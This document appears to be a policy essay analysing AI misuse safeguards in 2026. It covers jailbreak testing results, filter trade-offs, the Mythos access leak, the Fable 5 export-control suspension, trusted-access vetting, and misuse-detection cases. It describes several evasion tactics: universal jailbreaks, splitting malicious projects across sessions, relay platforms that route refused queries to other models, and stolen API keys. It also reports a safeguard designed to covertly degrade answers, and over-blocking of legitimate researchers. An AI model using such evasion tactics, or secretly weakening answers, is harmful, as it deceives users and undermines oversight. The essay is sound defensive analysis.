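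AISI links this progress to several changes that companies made at around the same time, including better refusal training, filters like Anthropic's, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Its figures therefore don't isolate the effect of filters, but they do show that protection depends more on the effort put into it than on how capable the model is. Across the models in one public competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. Systems were usually much better defended against biological misuse than against other kinds, and some answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, Davies stresses that attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved.

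Cybersecurity filters have done worse. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, according to the news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

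*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The team built 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more by hand. They tried these on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

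| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds because the team found no universal jailbreaks to price. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team fixed all the attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust to a model's responses, which cost more but tend to work better against strong defences. The automatic grader also missed about 24% of the successes that human judges identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as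 universal.

Other evidence shows that a clean test result does not prove a model is safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. CybersecAsia reported that Amazon researchers had found the narrower jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension.

Even so, the gap between the models is far too wide to be an artefact of the test. Models that rely on refusal training alone do worst. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time in every area they tested.

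FAR.AI attacked whole services, so we can't tell directly from its results how much of the protection came from filters. While preparing to release the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI disclosed that Sol itself had refused only 59% of requests in the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks. That is not robust, yet the service built around Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks were different, but it suggests that the layers around the model provided much of the protection.

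OpenAI also trained its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse more reliably, and Astra refused 91.5% of the same kind of requests. OpenAI reports that Astra turns down fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so training a model to refuse more reliably need not make it refuse more harmless requests.

### What the biology filter cost Fable 5's users

Filtering disrupts much more use when a company fears the model more and trusts the filter less. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, its safeguards as a whole triggered in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is still very large.

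Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, at launch, blocked users still got an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This was a nuisance for someone asking about a blood test, but it didn't help a biologist who wanted Fable 5 for things that Opus could not do.

Anthropic had deliberately included a *safety margin* of requests that were very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. To narrow it, the company described harmless uses in much more detail in the classifier's new rules and asked internal and external experts to comment. In August, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. People could now use Fable 5 to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results or study biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

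The new filter would stop about 15 of every 100 biology requests that the old one stopped. This is a big improvement for ordinary users and shows how many of the original blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic said the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement had no figure for how many it missed. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a looser boundary.

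Anthropic treats the filter's remaining blocks on professional research as intended because it considers that work dual-use, so tuning the filter further will not remove them.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5's users saw a notice when the biology or cybersecurity filter triggered. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that another safeguard was designed to secretly weaken the model's answers when someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

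Researchers objected to the policy within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

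Secretly weakening answers does have a security benefit, because an attacker can learn from an open refusal, while a weakened answer may only waste their time. But classifiers that look for rare misuse mostly flag honest people, as the threshold example shows, and the secrecy harms these people most. A researcher who gets an open refusal can complain, rephrase the question or use another model. If the answer is secretly weakened instead, the researcher may unknowingly build on it, which could cause harm in medicine or engineering.

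### What a filter can replace

When a request's harm is clear from its text, a filter can largely replace refusal training, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a good filter works better. Cunningham and colleagues treat the classifier's strength, rather than the underlying model's, as the main influence on how well a protected system resists attack. The operator has to keep finding and repairing weaknesses, because determined experts have broken even the best filters. For a model that refuses poorly, a filter increases the effort each successful attack takes, perhaps from minutes to hours of expert work.

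The tests behind this conclusion mostly left out the hardest cases. Timm and colleagues wrote half of their harmful requests to have little or no legitimate use, and asked experts to help remove any that someone could pass off as ordinary research. This is a sensible way to measure jailbreaks because it leaves little doubt about whether the model should have answered, but a high score is weak evidence about dual-use requests. Even after this screening, the experts partly disagreed about which requests in chemistry and explosives were harmful.

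A better classifier would not solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how a virus infects human cells, and 999 of them work on vaccines. The classifier gives all 1,000 messages the same score, so the service either blocks all 999 researchers or helps the one person who wants a weapon. Earlier messages in a conversation sometimes help, but a careful attacker can make those look like ordinary research too. Anthropic could cut fallbacks by 85% because a question about a blood test reads differently from a question about modifying a virus. The professional questions that Fable 5 still blocks read the same whoever sends them, so Anthropic can't answer them safely without knowing who is asking.

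## Can limiting who gets the full model replace safeguards?

A company can vet people before giving them access to a model, whereas a classifier scores each message without information about who sent it. If the company limits the model to a chosen group, it needs no safeguards against misuse by the public. If it gives that group the full model and everyone else a restricted version, the safeguards on the restricted version still have to work. Anthropic held a model back in April 2026 and released one in two versions in June.

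### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. The software developer Simon Willison agreed with the decision to limit access in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), noting that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

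According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

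Counts like these can mislead, because a model may report flaws that do not exist or exaggerate the ones that do. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet uses, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Of those, about 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating, which still leaves more than 1,000 serious flaws.

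Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic estimated that by late May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Many of the reports were recent, so the share of fixed flaws probably rose later. But a head start protects people only once they have installed the fixes, so in late May it was not yet protecting them from most of the reported flaws.

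Glasswing is the strongest case for restricting access in place of safeguards. In the same report, Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Anthropic could not have responsibly released Mythos Preview to the public, but defenders were still able to use it for several weeks.

### A leak on the first day

The restriction failed almost immediately, though apparently without serious harm. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used what it knew of Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.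 The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, which The Next Web dates to 21 April, so the unauthorised use had lasted about two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model, which made a leak almost inevitable. Suppose each person with access independently has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 people, about 86% with 2,000, and almost 100% with 8,000. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern.

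Lindner also concluded that China must already have had the model, but the only reason he gave was that an online chat group had managed to get it.

The group could use the model on someone else's servers but did not have a copy of its weights. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, cut off the group's access, trace what it had done and continue the programme. None of this would have been possible if the group had copied the weights. Unauthorised access through a partner is therefore a smaller problem than stolen weights, provided that the company notices the intruders. In this case, they were not removed for two weeks, which is a long time.

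On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Before getting access, each new partner had to meet the security requirements in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Both the defensive benefit and the chance of a leak grow with the number of users. With that many users, the company would have to assume that some were hostile, and it would need safeguards again.

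### One model in two versions

Anthropic wrote in its 2 June announcement that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called strong enough. The company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so it may have finished the work that week, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

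The launch tests were encouraging. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. When one of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, the model complied with none. However, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

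Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model the public used as Fable 5. Anthropic said the two versions performed effectively the same in the great majority of Fable 5 sessions, where no safeguard triggered. The public therefore had nearly all of the model's ordinary value, and only the safeguards blocked access to the rest.

The arrangement lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared the finding with government officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. The following afternoon, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes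 to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and early that evening the Commerce Department sent it an order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented, partly because the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export.

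The suspension exposed two weaknesses of tiered release that have little to do with jailbreaks. First, Anthropic had sorted its users by occupation and trustworthiness, but the government wanted them sorted by citizenship, and Anthropic hadn't collected that information. Second, releasing two versions of one model meant that a problem with one could affect access to the other, so vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 because of a reported weakness in the version they weren't using. If Anthropic had offered only the restricted version, the Amazon researchers would have had no public safeguard to get past.

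### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results on three models less capable than Fable 5 (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7), they found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic named as having tried this could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, and its marginal risk was close to zero.

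Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws and needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into working test scripts. She did not consider this a bypass, because the researchers had asked for repairs to faulty code, which defenders do every day. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

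A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's code. Moussouris accepted that the ability was dual-use but thought it far more valuable to defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that models of this class were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. Most of them had not seen Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence about what other models could do than about what Amazon had found.

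Officials described a much worse problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's concern that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

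Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own risk assessment, not a phone call. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported. Senator Mark Warner, who favours restrictions in some circumstances, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

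The evidence favours Anthropic on how severe the finding was. Officials have published nothing to support the claim that the workaround gave access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic named the models that reproduced the result, so others can check it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But most of this account comes from the company and an expert it chose.

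The government's worry about process is better founded. Outsiders had found a gap within three days of launch, and officials could not know that night whether it was the only one. The security writer Bruce Schneier had a point when he observed in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction had not lasted a week, since the safeguards did let through something Anthropic had meant them to block.

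Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers, like its biology ones, had a wide safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unblocked a task inside it. Blocking some harmless tasks as a margin is sensible engineering, but it makes bad headlines more likely. The more harmless tasks a company blocks, the more harmless bypasses testers can find, and people outside the company will struggle to tell those from the dangerous ones.

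After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Anthropic's post gives no scores for Amazon's finding, but the public evidence suggests roughly these:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models did the same |
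| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Apparently low, though officials disagreed |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into an attack | Middling: simple requests, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily others can learn it | High, since the press described it within days |

A scale like this would have shown the two sides in the June argument what they needed to test. It would not have settled the argument, because they disagreed about the facts that go into the first two rows.

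### What it took to bring the models back

On 26 June the government let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

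The vetted users got their version back five days before the public did. A company that knows who its users are can negotiate access for them separately, which nobody could do for the anonymous users of Fable 5.

Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and send them to Opus 4.8, but did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted these false alarms. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that attackers could go on using other models that find the same bugs. If Anthropic's own tests are right, she has the stronger argument, because the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Blocking it reliably therefore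 added very little security, though it did allow the model to return.

Anthropic later reversed much of the change. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public model could now look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Within three months of the order, Anthropic was offering everyone most of what Amazon had reported as a bypass. The new boundary is easier to justify because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, while a working exploit is more useful to attackers. It still inconveniences some defenders, because penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weak points, continued to fall back to an Opus model.

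### How trusted access checks people

Glasswing partners were mostly large organisations that Anthropic approached or approved one at a time. A trusted-access programme lets people apply, so the company needs a standard procedure for deciding which applicants to believe.

OpenAI's programme for biology research asks applicants for a verifiable identity, a link to an organisation, and authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission, and OpenAI may ask for further documents. A separate scheme covers selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers before granting a less restricted service.

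These checks look at the institution at least as much as the person. This makes sense because a company can't judge the character of a virologist in another city, but it can find out whether the virologist's laboratory exists, works on viruses, and has someone responsible for safety. The laboratory then does part of the supervision.

Anthropic runs two programmes for vetted users. The Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and in September Anthropic planned to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. All the other safeguards still apply to its members, so a thief who stole a biologist's login would not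 get help with writing exploits. Relaxing safeguards in only one field for each user also reduces the damage from a mistake in vetting.

Vetting can be useful even if it is imperfect. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about how a virus infects human cells, and one of them wants a weapon. If vetting admits 900 of the 999 honest researchers and has a 1 in 20 chance of admitting the dangerous applicant, the expected share of dangerous users among those admitted falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000. However, 99 honest researchers are refused access, and a dangerous person who is admitted faces fewer filters than before.

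The result depends heavily on the one-in-twenty chance of passing vetting, which is an invented figure. A lone impostor with no laboratory would probably have a lower chance. A state weapons programme would have a higher one, because it could apply through a real institute with real publications and a plausible mission. A scientist who passes every check and later turns to harm would be even more likely to get access, so vetted users still need monitoring.

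### How OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical"

OpenAI faced the same problem as Anthropic three months later, when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it step by step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections.

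OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that users could at first do defensive work, such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits. Trusted users in the Daybreak programme would get more advanced functions later.

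Anthropic had kept Mythos-level abilities from the public for nine weeks. Giving vetted testers a head start of a few days can reveal faults in the service, but it leaves too little time for repairs if a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix. The public could soon use the same underlying model as the testers, so OpenAI was relying mainly on its safeguards (refusal training, classifiers and monitoring) to block access to the model's dangerous abilities.

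OpenAI had used a stricter limit in June, when it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had told the government who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that this was not quite the process the company considered best.

### Charging for access: Grok's image tools

Some access limits involve hardly any vetting. Around the turn of 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make very large numbers of sexualised images from photographs of real women and children. On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images.

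This reduced what free users could make by asking Grok in public posts, but they could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. Paying users could continue as before. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

A payment record links the account to a bank card, which might deter someone who fears the police. But it does not show the company why a subscriber wants an image, or whether the person in the photograph has agreed. In the probability model, the paywall reduced the number of people making attempts but did not change *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Reducing the number of users could not solve the problem, because each subscriber could still do the harm alone.

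In mid-January X announced technical blocks that stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. X added further blocks in places where such images are illegal. The blocks lowered *q* itself, at least on the routes they covered. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that fewer of these images were appearing publicly on X. But the chatbot still produced sexualised images of real people in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented. The blocks did more than the paywall because they restricted the request itself, whether or not the user subscribed. They fell short because xAI had not applied them well everywhere.

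Vetting users would have been the wrong approach here in any case. Trusted access is useful when a known group of people has a legitimate need for something dangerous, but no profession needs to undress strangers in photographs, so nobody has a good claim to an unrestricted version.

### When restriction works, and whom it leaves out

Restricting access can replace safeguards against public misuse when the group with access is small, the company has verified its members, and the weights stay on secure servers. The company must also monitor the group closely enough to notice unauthorized users. Mythos Preview met most of these conditions. Anthropic's partners used it to find thousands of serious software flaws at a time when Anthropic could not yet have safeguarded it for general use. The people known to have gained unauthorized access reportedly attacked no one.

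A tiered release is a much weaker substitute for safeguards. Fable 5 and Astra needed strong safeguards because the public had the same underlying model as the vetted users. The tiers did let the company block dual-use requests from everyone else more strictly, because defenders and biologists had, or would later have, their own route to the full model. A less precise safeguard was therefore acceptable, but it still had to prevent misuse.

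Limiting access often leaves out the people with the least protection of their own. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Giving limited places to such partners is sensible, and small organisations benefit when a large supplier repairs software they also use. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a single program also has their own code to defend. Moussouris expects that most organisations in greatest need of AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

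Biologists lacked access for a different reason. The biology block had kept them off Fable 5 since June, and Anthropic had hoped to admit some researchers to a trusted access programme within weeks. In September it was still only enrolling the first participants, so for about three months most professional biologists could use neither version for their work. When a company blocks a field and promises trusted access, the promise does not reduce the harm to researchers until the programme opens.

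Restricting access by nationality excludes many more people. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, but in September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government to admit others. Some European lawmakers described the US government's power to shut off access as a "kill switch". Hospitals and power companies outside the United States run much of the same software as American ones, and the Commerce Department's licensing rules don't stop attackers from targeting them.

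## What do monitoring, bans and usage policies catch, and what do they miss?

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, but people there still use them by disguising their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) or buying access from resellers who hold accounts elsewhere. A company that restricts access to a model therefore has to keep looking for excluded people who got in, as well as for permitted users who break the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is probably the most detailed public account of this work. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

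### From a written rule to a ban

Enforcement starts with a usage policy, the rules a customer accepts when opening an account. Anthropic's policy prohibits weapons design, for example, and a separate policy lists the regions it serves. Such rules give the company grounds to close an account without having to prove a crime. The later steps need more than a written rule:

| Step | What the company does | What it needs |
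|---|---|---|
| Flag | Automated systems mark suspicious requests or accounts | Access to the text, at least while the model is answering |
| Investigation | Staff connect requests across sessions and accounts, and work out who is behind them | Stored conversations and account records |
| Ban | The company closes every account it can link to the person or group | An identity that the user cannot cheaply replace |
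| Sharing | The company informs other AI firms, affected platforms and authorities | Solid evidence, and a recipient who can act on it |

Monitoring and bans depend most on stored data and stable identities. If the company deletes each conversation once the model has answered, investigators can't compare today's request with last week's. If a banned user can return under a new name, investigators have to find that user again.

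Investigations can also start with a tip from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic's own flags had apparently missed the operation. After confirming the tip, Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

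### Harm that shows only across sessions

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, running several copies at once and giving each a role, as in a small engineering team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

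Other weapons work looked even more ordinary. A freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and detonate without a person's approval. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team, eight had done only normal freelance jobs. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods for Russian defence customers through other countries. Anthropic finds this kind of buying especially hard to catch because each price request, tender document or supplier search looks routine on its own.

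Splitting up a project also makes refusals less reliable. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions.

Sometimes a conversation that is part of a fraud contains nothing a model would obviously refuse. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, so an investigator had to know that the studio advertised its service as fully human to recognise the fraud.

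These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that an account's history can reveal misuse that a single request does not. They are weaker evidence that monitoring can prevent harm, because the misuse was often recognized late.

Some attacks happen too quickly for human review to stop them. Criminals suspected by Anthropic of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes a campaign that, according to Google, could compromise thousands of login credentials in six hours. An analyst who reads the transcripts the next morning can warn the victims and help other companies prepare, but by then the thieves already have the data.

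### Five cases from biology

Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for dual-use work that could in principle support a biological weapon. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Singh (2026) summarizes the cases fairly in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, but "blocked" in the headline is too strong, because Anthropic's filters let through most of the work in three of the five cases.

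The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform hid the content of its traffic by using a service with zero data retention. Its developer had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

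Anthropic banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results.

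The case supports the dependence argument in one respect, since the investigation began only because a safeguard had blocked something. It also shows that a ban may achieve little against an organisation with customers to serve.

In the second case, a researcher used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the models had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the report's best evidence that a control reduced uplift, but the control was a filter rather than monitoring, which found the researcher only after much of the planning was done.

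The third case developed much faster, with more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude through a reseller's account within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The classifier did not block the exchange because the proposal concerned weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

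The work took an hour, which was too short for any investigation to stop it. In August, Opus 5 also answered the biology questions that were blocked on Fable 5, so the "less capable" fallback could evidently still help a professional a lot.

In the last two cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let through most of this work, in which experts studied new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts for connecting from regions it does not serve. It could apply that rule without judging the researchers' intentions, but the rule would have given it no reason to ban the same people doing the same work in a supported country.

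Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that classifiers cannot be the only protection for dual-use biology, and that it also needs stored data and evidence of who its users are. It argues for trusted access on these grounds.

### Whose account is it?

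Accounts do not reliably correspond to individual people. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case had more than a dozen people behind one account, while the Iranian spyware developer used free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that fail to provide it. Identity checks are not conclusive either, since one criminal group in Anthropic's report used automation to pass them on exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the verified accounts for later use.

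Stolen access is harder to notice because the account belongs to an honest customer. Programs connect to a hosted model with an *API key*, a secret code that works much like a password. The suspected ShinyHunters members stole keys from organisations they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

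In both cases, Anthropic's records would have pointed to the customer whose key the attacker had stolen. The thieves took all these keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It stole some keys but never reached the model.

Criminals also resell unauthorised access to powerful models through underground services, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls this practice "LLMJacking". Anthropic found one group that sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' login details to sell to other resellers.

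A usage policy has little force in this market, because a reseller or a company whose access was stolen accepted the terms, and the person sending the requests may never have seen them.

### After the ban

Organised groups can plan for bans and replace the accounts they lose. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a distillation campaign, and quickly shifted to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. In the earlier probability model, an attacker loses about 50 accounts for each success against a robust service with weak monitoring. At that rate, 5,000 accounts would yield about 100 successes.

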